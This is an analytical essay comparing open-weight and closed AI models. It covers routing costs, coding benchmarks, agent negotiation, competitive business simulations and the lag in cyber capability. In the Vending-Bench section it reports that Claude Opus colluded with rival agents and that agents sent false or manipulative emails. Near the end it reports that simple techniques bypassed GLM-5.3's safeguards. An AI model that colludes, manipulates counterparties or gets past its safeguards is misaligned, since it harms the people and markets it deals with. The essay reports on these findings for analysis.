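A company can use a routing system to send easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to a strong model. To build one, it collects past requests, has both models answer them and grades the answers. It then trains a small program, the router, to estimate how likely the cheap model is to succeed on a new request. If the estimate is above a chosen cutoff, the cheap model gets the request, and otherwise the strong one does. Raising the cutoff costs more money but reduces errors.

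A cascade works without a prediction. The cheap model tries every request first, and a check decides whether the strong model has to try as well. For an invoice, a program could check whether the individual items add up to the total. If c is the cheap model's cost per request, s the strong model's cost, and h the share of requests that go to the strong model, the average costs are

(1 − h)c + hs for the router and c + hs for the cascade.

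Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) puts the cost per task at $0.72 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $3.26 for GPT-6 Astra. If a fifth of the tasks went to Astra, a router would cost $1.23 per task and a cascade $1.37, saving 62% and 58% over using Astra for everything. These figures exclude the cost of the router or the check. They also assume that the system recognises the hard cases, and each one it misses becomes an error that may go unnoticed.

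An open-weight model can be the cheap model in such a system and handle most of the tasks on the company's own machines. In the radiology archive, about 16% of the sampled reports covered several body regions, and the model picked a suitable template for only 54% of those, compared with 88% of the others. If the hospital sent only the multi-region reports to a person or a better model that got them all right, the overall share of suitable templates would rise from 82% to 90%.

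However, the second model has to be better at the hard cases. Puttkammer and colleagues gave the same model more time to reason on 111 reports that it had classed as covering several examinations, and it made no real difference. The model chose the best templates for 45 reports at the lowest reasoning setting, 47 at the middle and 41 at the highest. And if privacy is the reason for using an open-weight model, the hard cases can't go to a closed service either.

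### Choosing between two models that both do the job

When an open-weight and a closed model both meet the requirement at a similar price, the choice often depends on privacy. *AAS-RAIL* (2026), a study of extracting data about industrial products, tested closed models alongside open-weight models that run fast enough on a single desktop computer, an NVIDIA DGX Spark. It set this limit on the open-weight models because such data is often confidential, which makes running the model locally important. A slightly more accurate closed model isn't a realistic option for a manufacturer that can't send its data to an outside service.

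Control matters most to users who have to prove that their system works. Mansuri and colleagues point out that providers retire hosted versions within months, so a hospital has to validate its system repeatedly. With downloaded weights, the hospital decides when a newer model is worth another validation, but it also has to maintain the machine.

Running a model locally isn't enough to make it secure. The hospital in *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* also separated the model from the rest of its network, blocked outgoing data with firewall rules, and monitored whether the isolation held. The House investigators accept that running Chinese models on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. But this doesn't fix problems in the weights. According to Bot Mutiny, the investigators cite researchers who found that some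 Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that tests such a model only on ordinary requests would miss this.

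## Tasks where a better model keeps paying

An accounts department that already gets nearly every invoice right has little reason to buy a better model, but programmers who work with coding agents may have reason to buy one every time it comes out, because they can always give it harder work. For them, the argument for ignoring the lag can fail because the capability their work requires may not be fixed, or because capability above that level may still add value.

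### Lambert's case for paying more

In *Open and closed models are on different exponentials*, a June essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert (2026) argues that coding agents are the first large market in which customers will keep paying a substantial premium for a more intelligent model. He thinks agents crossed a threshold around the time of Claude Opus 4.5, after which people obviously got more done with an agent than without one. He expects that those who rely on agents "will always pay more for the best", whereas a simple threshold view implies that many of them should have stopped caring about further improvements at that point. He says he would pay $2,000 a month himself.

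If a programmer's time costs $100 an hour, then compared with having no agent, the best agent at $2,000 a month pays for itself once it saves 20 hours a month. But a cheaper open-weight agent might save most of those hours. If the cheaper agent costs $200 a month, the best one has to save 18 more hours a month than the cheaper one to justify its price.

If models become so good that more intelligence stops being useful, Lambert expects the labs to compete on speed and energy use instead, so customers would still have a reason to prefer one model to another. He builds open models for a living, so he has no obvious motive to talk up closed ones, but he argues mostly from his own experience as a user.

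He expects many companies to be exceptions. Elsewhere in the Interconnects essay, he predicts that they will find an open model that is good enough for one task and keep it because replacing it is expensive. He also predicts that the market around open models will end up larger than OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

Open-weight models now do much of the work that customers recently paid a premium for, so a customer whose tasks haven't changed since last year can stop paying it. This is a problem for Lambert's "always". Cloutier and colleagues write that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that lifted Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) describes near-exponential growth in the use of open models.

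This reply is good for customers whose work stays the same but weaker for those whose work changes. Lambert had already written in February that costs fall dramatically once an open model can do a given task, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible. Which effect matters more to a team depends on how serious the consequences of a failed attempt are and whether the team's jobs are getting harder.

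### The cost of an accepted result

A team can compare two models by what it pays for each result it accepts. Suppose a run of the model costs m, a programmer's review of the result costs r, and the result is good with probability p. If the review finds a fault, the team discards the result and runs the model again. When attempts are independent, the first good result takes 1/p attempts on average, and the team pays for both a run and a review each time. So

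cost per accepted result = (m + r) / p.

An open-weight model might cost $1 a run and succeed 60% of the time, while a closed model costs $5 a run and succeeds 80% of the time.

| Cost of one review | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $3.33 | $7.50 |
| $11 | $20.00 | $20.00 |
| $20 | $35.00 | $31.25 |

With cheap reviews, the price of a run decides the matter. With expensive ones, the team loses more by paying a programmer to read code that it then throws away. The two models cost the same when

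r = (0.6 × 5 − 0.8 × 1) / (0.8 − 0.6) = $11.

At $100 an hour, that is less than seven minutes of a programmer's time, and a careful review of a large code change usually takes longer.

However expensive reviews get, the closed model can never be more than 25% cheaper per accepted result, because the price of a run becomes negligible and the difference depends only on the success rates. If reviews were free, the open-weight model would be 73% cheaper.

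The result is similar with real prices. The Kotlin programming language's website (2026) ranks coding agents and lists their average cost per task. In November, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 75.3% of the tasks at $0.84 each, and the open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 67.7% at $0.08. The two models break even at a review cost of about $6.70, or four minutes of review at $100 an hour. This break-even cost is sensitive to small errors in the success rates. If DeepSeek were really only half as far behind, it would rise to about $14.

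The same ranking shows that open-weight models are not necessarily cheap and that a higher price does not always buy better results. Kimi K3 solved 66.7% of the tasks at $1.75 each, so Opus 5.5 is the better choice whatever a review costs. Claude Fable 5.1 cost three times as much as Opus 5.5 and solved slightly fewer tasks.

The formula assumes that retries are independent, but models often fail the same task repeatedly, as GPT-5 did in METR's tests. The web framework Ruby on Rails (2026) has a leaderboard with 21 tasks, each run three times. Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of the 63 runs and solved 20 of the tasks at least once, so three of its five failures were on the one task it never solved. If failures were independent, it would fail all three runs on about one task in 2,000. A team that followed the formula would keep retrying such a task indefinitely, when it should give up and write the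 code itself. The formula makes any model with tasks it can never do look better than it is, and the weaker model probably has more of them.

It also assumes that the review catches every failure. At $100 an hour, $1 pays for 36 seconds of a reviewer's time, so a $1 review is normally an automatic test, which misses faults that nobody thought to test for. If the review in the first example misses one in ten bad results, about six of every 100 results the team accepts from the open-weight model are bad, compared with two or three from the closed model. If repairing a bad result later costs more than about $110, the closed model is cheaper even with $1 reviews.

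### How far software is from a ceiling

Models already score close to the maximum on some programming tasks. On the Ruby on Rails leaderboard, Kimi K3 scores 90% and Fable 5.1 scores 92%, a difference of about one run in 63. A team doing similar work gains almost nothing from using Fable 5.1 instead of Kimi K3.

A better model keeps helping on larger and less clearly specified jobs. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, tests whether the maintainers of a software project would accept a model's changes. More than 20 open-source developers wrote the tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task.

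FrontierCode gives zero to any solution that fails a "blocker" criterion. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes blockers as faults that a maintainer would treat as a hard stop. Other solutions earn a weighted share of the points, so a model's score isn't simply the share of tasks it solves. The table combines figures from Cognition and from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, with scores on the earlier version 1.1 where they exist.

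| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) | – | 49.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (closed) | 50.9% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (closed) | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | – | 19.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open) | 43.9% | 19.3% |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 44.2% | 17.7% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 49.1%, while the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 19.9%. A user with work like this would get much worse results from an open-weight model, and would benefit from a model better than any available today.

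The distance to 100% may overstate the practical room for improvement, because the test may require more than the projects did. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the real project adopted, partly because reviewers found rare cases that the original change had missed.

The open-weight models also do much worse on version 2.0 than on version 1.1. Kimi K3's score was 81% of Opus 5.5's on version 1.1 and is 39% of it on version 2.0. The reference solutions in version 2.0 change 89% more lines of code, and the tasks have 43% more blocking criteria. But Gemini 4 Argon, a closed model, also lost nearly half of its score, so the new version separates a few leading models from all other models, open and closed.

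Open-weight models have caught up quickly on another hard test, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reported a Terminal-Bench 4 score of 21.5% for Kimi K3 in September, when Fable 5.1 had 55.8%. Kimi K3.1 Pro has since scored 59.7% on version 4.1, according to Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026). On FrontierCode 2.0, moving from K3 to K3.1 Pro added about two points.

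Cognition points to a difference between the tests that could explain this. A Terminal-Bench task spells out what the program must do, in one case down to how many times faster it has to run. FrontierCode leaves more for the model to work out, such as which of the project's conventions to follow, or that the bug described in the request also occurs in neighbouring code. If open-weight models are mainly behind at inferring what the user wants, a team can make up some of the difference by writing better instructions, though the extra time costs money. The evidence for this explanation is thin because it comes from two benchmarks and a company that sells an agent for loosely specified work.

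Further training can also close much of the gap. Cognition made SWE-2.1 by training Kimi K3 on Cognition's own tasks. It scores 41.3% on FrontierCode 2.0, within six points of Opus 5.5 in the same set of results. Cognition designed both the test and the training, so SWE-2.1 may be especially good at the skills this test measures. On Terminal-Bench 4.1 it scores 50.0%, almost ten points below Kimi K3.1 Pro. Few companies can train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but those that can are able to improve on the downloaded model's score.

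Other office work seems to have even more room for improvement. On the Remote Labor Index, a test made from freelance projects, Anthropic reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5. Yet Anthropic evidently thinks many jobs don't need Fable, even though it has the most to gain from selling it. For most everyday coding and knowledge work, it recommends starting with Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token.

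### Research mathematics

Nobody can name a level of mathematical ability beyond which more would be useless, whereas a project's maintainers can at least say what a perfect code change would look like.

Mathematical logic gives a reason to doubt that such a level exists. In the standard axiom systems of mathematics, no program can calculate an upper limit on the length of a theorem's shortest proof from the length of its statement. If one could, a computer could decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit, and Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this in general. Some short theorems therefore have only enormously long proofs, and any model with fixed computing time will miss some theorems. But mathematicians may not care about those theorems, and the practical ceiling could be lower, for instance if people lost interest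 in proofs they couldn't understand.

The requirement also changes whenever a model meets it. Once somebody has proved a theorem, a second proof is usually much less valuable, whereas a department can process the same kind of invoice for years. A model that could prove everything proved so far might still not help with the next problem.

In the First Proof results from October, the ProofCouncil harness solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. Those two cost about $926 each, roughly 180 times as much as each of the first seven. A mathematician who had spent months on one of them would probably consider that cheap.

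The system built on Kimi K3 solved none of the ten, so it has no cost per accepted result. Zero out of ten is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, but the system's errors suggest the rate is much lower.

Cheap review can help a weaker model even on these tasks, provided the model sometimes succeeds. An expert may need days to find the flaw in a written proof, but a computer can check a proof in a formal language for almost nothing. If checking is free, a model that costs $1 a run and succeeds once in a hundred attempts would produce a proof for $100 on average.

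### Longer jobs and less supervision

A model that was good enough may no longer be good enough once its user starts asking for more. Suppose a programmer has a job with eight parts, each of which takes an hour. The open-weight model gets 90% of the parts right and costs $1 per part. The closed model gets 95% right and costs $3 per part. The programmer can pay $15 to check each part as it is finished, and rerun only the parts that failed. Or the programmer can hand over the whole job and pay $50 to review it once at the end, but then the model has to redo the whole job if any part failed.

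| Way of working | Open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting one part right | 90% | 95% |
| Chance of getting all eight right in one go | 43% | 66% |
| Cost of the job, checking every part | $142 | $152 |
| Cost of the job, one review at the end | $135 | $112 |

The open-weight model is cheaper as long as the programmer checks every part. Handing over the whole job saves money with either model, but it saves so much more with the closed one that the closed model becomes the better choice. A small difference per part adds up over the whole job, as in the earlier twenty-step example.

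The programmer could stay with the open-weight model and keep checking every part, but the job would then cost $142, compared with $112 using the closed model and less supervision. So the requirement rises because the better model allows a cheaper way of working.

Cognition's earlier model, SWE-2, fell further behind Fable 5.1 when the tasks got larger. In September, Cognition reported that SWE-2 came within a point of Fable 5.1 on FrontierCode 1.1 and cost 64% less. On the larger tasks of version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9%, more than eight points behind Fable 5.1. A team that chose SWE-2 for its price in September could have regretted it by November if it had started delegating larger jobs.

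It is less clear how many users are doing this. Cognition writes that users increasingly want models to work autonomously, and Anthropic advertises Fable 5.2 for work that runs for days. Both companies sell autonomous agents, and neither statement includes usage figures. Some programmers will also want to keep checking every part of the code because they have to understand and maintain it. For them, a cheap model that needs close supervision may remain good enough for a long time.

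### Need or preference?

People also buy the newest model when they don't need it. Lambert compares the best closed models to an iPhone, which spares its owner the small annoyances of a cheaper phone. In the same Interconnects essay, he writes that many companies are probably pushing agents on employees who will get very little out of them. So high sales of the best model are poor evidence that it does better work for everyone who pays for it.

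Expert users' choices can be hard to interpret too. Cloutier and colleagues may prefer Fable 5 to the higher-scoring Kimi K3 because Fable is better at things their tests miss, which would be a reason to pay for the model. But they may instead prefer it for Anthropic's software, and someone could in principle build equally good software around Kimi.

A team could test whether a better model is worth paying for by randomly assigning its tasks to two models in the same harness, without telling the programmers which is which. It would record the cost of each run, the time spent on review, the share of results accepted and any repairs in the following weeks. If the better model lowers the cost of an accepted result, the team has a reason to pay for it. If the costs are the same and the programmers still ask for the newest model once they see the names, their choice reflects a preference rather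 than a saving.

A medium-sized company could run such a test. A team needs about 550 tasks for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on the Kotlin tasks, at the usual 5% significance level. Twenty programmers who each delegate five tasks a day would reach the total of about 1,100 tasks in eleven working days.

What users do after switching to a better model is also evidence of whether they needed it. If they did, they will probably start giving it longer jobs, and they could leave routine ones to a cheaper model. Users who move everything at once, including work the old model almost never got wrong, probably either prefer the new model or want to avoid managing two.

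The random test has to include some jobs that the team still does by hand. If it covers only tasks that the old model already handles, it can't detect the gain from jobs that only the new model can do, and Lambert expects people to keep paying for that gain.

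## Contests in which the stronger model wins

The argument for ignoring the lag has a fourth premise, that the payoff does not depend on what other people's models can do. This is true for a programmer, whose agent gets as much done as before when another company buys a better one, but it is false in a contest. A litigant's agent may start losing cases when an opponent buys a better one.

### Why improving both sides changes nothing

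Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings gives the first player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400)),

where A and B are the two players' ratings. A player who is 100 points ahead has an expected score of about 64%, and one who is 400 points ahead about 91%. The level makes no difference. If a player rated 1,500 and one rated 1,600 both gain 1,000 points, they play far better chess, but the weaker one still expects only 36%.

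The formula is the same as the one behind the ECI, except that the opponent's rating replaces the benchmark's difficulty. A benchmark doesn't get harder, so models eventually pass nearly all of it, but an opponent improves too. Someone who uses open-weight models against the best closed ones could get better work from every new release and still lose just as often. If progress sped up while the lag in months stayed the same, the capability gap would widen and they would lose more often.

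A contest's format can magnify a small lead. A player who wins 64% of single games, with no draws, wins a best-of-eleven match about 83% of the time.

Contests also give both sides a reason to pay for a better model, even though the advantage cancels out if both do. Suppose two equally matched parties dispute $100,000, and a better model costs $5,000 and gives its user a 100-point lead. If only one party buys it, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 64%, which is worth $14,000. The other party then has the same reason to buy it. Once both have it, their chances are even again, and each has spent $5,000.

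### Agents that bargain for people

The clearest test with real goods is Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings, and did not intervene once trading began. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, each participant had an even chance of getting the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model.

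For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the mean price, which was $20.05. Instructions to bargain hard had no measurable effect.

The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, compared with 4.05 for Opus deals. Among the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce. Anthropic sells both models and the participants were volunteers from its staff, but the random assignment makes the price difference fairly convincing.

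Such a disadvantage would be hard to notice from experience alone. Even when one player has a 100-point Elo lead, it takes about 100 games without draws to have an 80% chance of showing that the players are unequal, and most people buy far fewer houses than that.

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that negotiated prices for cars, electronics and property. The stronger model was DeepSeek-R1, which is open-weight. Against it, weaker models paid 1 to 2% more as buyers and received 7 to 14% less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same role. One of the weaker models, GPT-3.5, was closed. The models are old, but a 2% difference would still add $8,000 to the price of a $400,000 house.

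*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) used newer models and simulated supply contracts. GPT-5.2 earned $931 on average when it sold to the smaller GPT-5-mini. With the roles reversed, GPT-5-mini earned $680, or 27% less. These mixed pairs always reached a deal and captured about 97% of the possible joint gain. So the weaker model got a smaller share, but a user who compared the result with having no deal would have been satisfied.

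These negotiations also have a threshold, because an agent must first avoid deals that lose money. When Liang and Xu paired each model with itself, the weakest tier agreed to a contract that lost money for one party in 19.2% of negotiations, while the strongest tier never did. A simple program that calculates the profit and blocks bad contracts would solve most of this problem, but it wouldn't help the weaker agent get a larger share.

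### Which model is stronger at the table?

The model that scores higher on a general index doesn't reliably win a negotiation. In Liang and Xu's tests, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max kept 27% of the joint gain when it sold to the flagship models of OpenAI and Google. Those models kept 43% and 48% as sellers. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between model size and bargaining results, although larger Gemini models did better than smaller ones. Zhu and colleagues found a clear link between size and results within the Qwen2.5 family. Size and capability seem to help among related models, but differences in training can outweigh them when the models come from different companies.

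One reason may be that current agents often fail to use what they understand. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what the other side valued. The agents described those preferences accurately but didn't reliably get better deals. The opening offers largely determined the outcome.

Training for a particular role can matter more than general strength. In *Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026), fifteen agents played 1,049 games in which one agent asks for money and another, holding $100, tries to keep it. Claude Opus 4.6 gave away 30% of its money on average, while the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 gave away 1.9%. Which agent held the money explained 47% of the variation in the results, and which agent asked for it explained 2%. Without the most extreme agents, the figures were 22% and 4%.

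Sadab and colleagues also trained a small open-weight model, with 4 billion parameters, on transcripts in which the holder never gave in. Its losses fell from 95% of the money to 1%. No frontier model could do much better, so a small model can come close to the best possible result in this role. But the role is unusually easy because refusing everything is a perfect strategy, whereas a purchasing agent has to agree to some deals.

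### Rivals in the same market

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by Andon Labs, several AI agents run vending machines at the same location for a year and compete for the same customers. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models' results there with their results when running a business alone. The average profit was $3,076 alone and $1,447 with competitors, so a company that tested its agent alone would have greatly overestimated its profit in a competitive market. The largest falls were among the most capable models.

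The strongest models did not seem to target weaker ones for deception. Li and colleagues found no link between the capability gap and the rate of false or manipulative emails, but with twelve models they could have missed a moderate one.

One game included an open-weight model, Kimi K3. According to the Japanese technology site TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol finished a July 2026 round with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi with about $3,200. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were. Kimi came close to the frontier on many benchmarks that summer, but it ended the round with less than half as much as either closed model. This was a single round, though, and Opus colluded with rivals during it, so the balances don't reflect business skill alone.

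Models can also rank differently when playing alone than when competing. On the single-player leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, Opus 5 averaged $11,182 and GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619, the reverse of their order when they competed in July. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that in September GPT-6 Sol was well ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 both alone and in competition, though it lost one of the four games.

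An AI agent running a real business has to find customers before a rival's slightly better agent matters much. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models start real businesses and compete to make the most profit. Five of the businesses listed in December 2026 had between zero and four sales each and had lost between $95 and $503.

### Trading, litigation and war

A trading program has to receive accurate prices, place its orders correctly and stay within its risk limits. If it occasionally buys a million shares instead of a thousand, it can't compete, however well it predicts prices. These requirements are thresholds, and an open-weight model can meet them whatever models other traders use.

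Traders compete to notice a wrong price first. If a share worth $50 is on sale for $49, the fastest trader buys until the price reaches $50, which leaves no profit for the others. If every trader became twice as fast, the same one would still get the profit, but prices would be right sooner. That helps people who trade for other reasons, such as retirement savers. A saver who holds a broad index fund for thirty years isn't competing in this way.

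A simulation suggests that this kind of advantage could disappear when the other traders are also strong. In the moderately difficult markets simulated in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), weaker AI traders reached a price that reflected their combined information 69% of the time and were confidently wrong 15% of the time. Frontier models got all 144 such markets right. A better trader could therefore profit by correcting the weaker group's prices, but not the frontier group's. In the hardest markets, frontier models were right no more often than the weaker ones, although they made fewer confident errors.

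In litigation, a model has to find the relevant documents, cite cases that exist and meet the court's deadlines. A party that fails at any of these may lose to an opponent who uses no AI. The relative strength of the models starts to matter in the argument, where each side tries to be more persuasive. It matters most in close cases, because the facts and the law limit how much persuasion can achieve. A borrower who signed a valid contract and didn't pay will probably lose with any model.

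A stronger opposing model also affects cases that settle out of court. If it cuts the chance of winning a $100,000 claim from 50% to 36%, a reasonable settlement falls by about $14,000. A law firm that uses an open-weight model to keep its clients' files private has to weigh that privacy against the possible loss.

Military uses have some unusually strict thresholds. A drone's model has to fit on a small onboard computer and keep working when the enemy jams the radio link, which rules out a closed model unless its developer hands over the weights. The drone's model also has to distinguish soldiers from civilians reliably enough to meet the laws of war, even if the enemy's drones are worse at it.

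A slightly better model could decide a fight between two otherwise equal drones, because the outcome depends on which one evades, deceives or reacts faster, as it does between attackers and defenders in computer security. But a war also depends on factories, terrain, training and numbers, so an army with ten times as many drones might win with the weaker model.

### Could a developer's lead widen itself?

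AI developers compete too, and they can use their models to do research on better models. A developer with a better model could then improve faster, get further ahead and improve faster still. A simple formula helps to show what this argument requires:

rate of improvement = K × f(C),

where C is the capability of the developer's current model, K is its computing power for research, and f describes how much a model of that capability speeds up the work.

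If two developers have the same K and f, the one behind progresses from each level of capability as fast as the leader did from that level. A four-month lag therefore stays at four months, no matter how strongly better models speed up research. But the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up. At 2 ECI points a month, a four-month lag is a gap of 8 points, and if automation doubled the pace, it would be 16. The open-weight developer's customers would wait no longer for any given capability, but they would do worse in contests.

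The leader needs another advantage for the lag itself to grow, most obviously more compute. If research speed is proportional to compute, a developer with half the leader's compute needs twelve months for progress that takes the leader six, so a lag of four months at the start of that progress becomes ten by the end. Proportionality is an extreme assumption, but automated researchers do need chips to run and to test their ideas.

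Pilz and colleagues note that the largest investors have increased their compute spending faster than others and may develop algorithms and hardware that they don't share. Network effects and economies of scale could keep a leader commercially ahead even after its model loses its advantage, and the revenue could pay for more compute. A leading lab can also use its newest model in its own research months before anyone else can.

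Several things work against a runaway lead. Followers can copy a method once it is public, which takes far less compute than discovering it. They can also rent the leader's released models for research, so their f doesn't depend only on models they built. Past lags show no clear runaway either. Some analysts find that followers are catching up faster, some that the lag is steady, and some that it is growing. This is only modestly reassuring, because much of the record comes from years when models did little of the research.

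Automated research seems more likely to widen the capability gap than to lengthen the lag, unless compute becomes much more unequal or the leaders stop releasing their best models.

### How much a small lead is worth

Other advantages can easily outweigh a small lead in model strength. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini bargained in Liang and Xu's study, swapping their roles shifted the buyer's share of the gain by 17 percentage points. Changing how much each side lost from delay, as set in the prompt, shifted it by about 40. A buyer who can wait may therefore do better with a weaker agent than a hurried buyer does with a stronger one. Private data, a faster connection or a skilled lawyer can have the same effect. So can luck in a single contest, since a player rated 100 Elo points lower still has an expected score of 36%.

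A contest may also have a ceiling beyond which more skill doesn't improve results. Two competent players of tic-tac-toe, for example, always draw. Elo ratings rise only with better results, so two players near the ceiling may have the same rating despite a large difference in general capability.

When a lead matters, a user can rent a closed model for the contest and use an open-weight one for routine work. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) describes broader proposals to give everyone access to a basic agent service or to certify agents so that each deals only with others of similar capability. Certification would be hard to apply to a house sale, because the buyer wants a particular house and can't choose the seller's agent.

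## Dangerous capabilities and the time defenders have

Someone who bargains through an AI agent loses money when the other side gets a better agent. But an attacker's model only has to be good enough to exploit a known flaw in the software a company runs. The attack then keeps working after stronger models come out, until someone fixes the software or blocks the attack in some other way.

Misuse, like reading invoices, therefore often depends on whether a model is good enough for the task. The accounts department needed 98% of its invoices right because an unnoticed error was expensive. An attacker's threshold can be low, because a failed attempt often costs little more than running the model. Reliability matters more when a defender is watching the network, because a failed attempt may alert the defender.

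The lag still matters because it largely determines how long defenders have before a dangerous capability is freely available. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this the preparation time. While only closed models have the capability, their developers can watch for misuse and block it. Suppose a hospital group needs five months to replace its oldest systems after it learns that frontier models can break into them. If open-weight models lag by six months, the group finishes a month before they catch up, but if they lag by four, it is exposed for a month.

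### How far behind open-weight models are in cybersecurity

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compares GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models. One part of the study uses 70 narrow tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw or analysing an unfamiliar program. Eighteen suit a technical person with little security knowledge, 25 suit someone with one to three years of security experience, 19 suit someone with up to ten years, and 8 suit an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task.

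| Open-weight model | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost per task, closed | Cost per task, open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months | $15.17 | $6.12 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $12.50 | $0.28 |

The costs cover only tasks that both models in the same table row solved every time. GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 at all four levels of difficulty, although the result for the hardest level is less certain because it had only eight tasks.

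The other part of the study uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must break into and move through on its own. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading cyber model even when it was new. A full-length run cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek.

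Together, the two parts give a lag of 4 to 7 months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months. The lag has probably shrunk, but the two ranges overlap, the new one comes from only two models, and AISI hasn't published the older results model by model.

AISI considers its cyber ranges weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. When a model gets stuck halfway through one, AISI also can't tell whether the model lacks the security skill for the next step or has lost track of a long job. The ranges have no defenders who react. AISI made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than the results suggest. AISI based the costs on the developers' advertised prices, although it ran the open-weight models through other providers.

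Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models and level with the closed frontier of 6 to 7 months earlier. The ranking uses Epoch AI's Cyber ECI, which combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in much the same way as Epoch's general index. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model can write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Epoch's estimate doesn't show that the lag has grown since July, because Epoch and AISI used different tests and different open-weight models.

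Both estimates are averages over many tasks, and a single jump at the frontier can make open-weight models take more or less time to catch up. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was about seven months ahead of the trend on the Cyber ECI. AISI warned in July that it couldn't tell from its results whether open-weight models would repeat that jump. If open-weight models had stayed 4 to 7 months behind the old trend, they would have matched Mythos Preview between March and June 2027.

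### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2. According to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, the company used the same base model and got all the improvement from further training. It held the weights back for two weeks to finish its safety evaluations.

GLM-5.3 was much better at cybersecurity than GLM-5.2. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2 scored only about half as high as GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench, which tests writing exploits for real flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that when Z.ai ran the same benchmark on GLM-5.3 and several other models, only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher than GLM-5.3. Japan's AI Safety Institute later found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超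 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to this approach. The company argues, in a news report by Baptista and Chen, that small security teams and open-source developers need such tools too. Z.ai also said it had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen requests. Critics replied that safeguards are harder to enforce once people can download and alter the model.

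Anthropic's own assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), supports the critics. It found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

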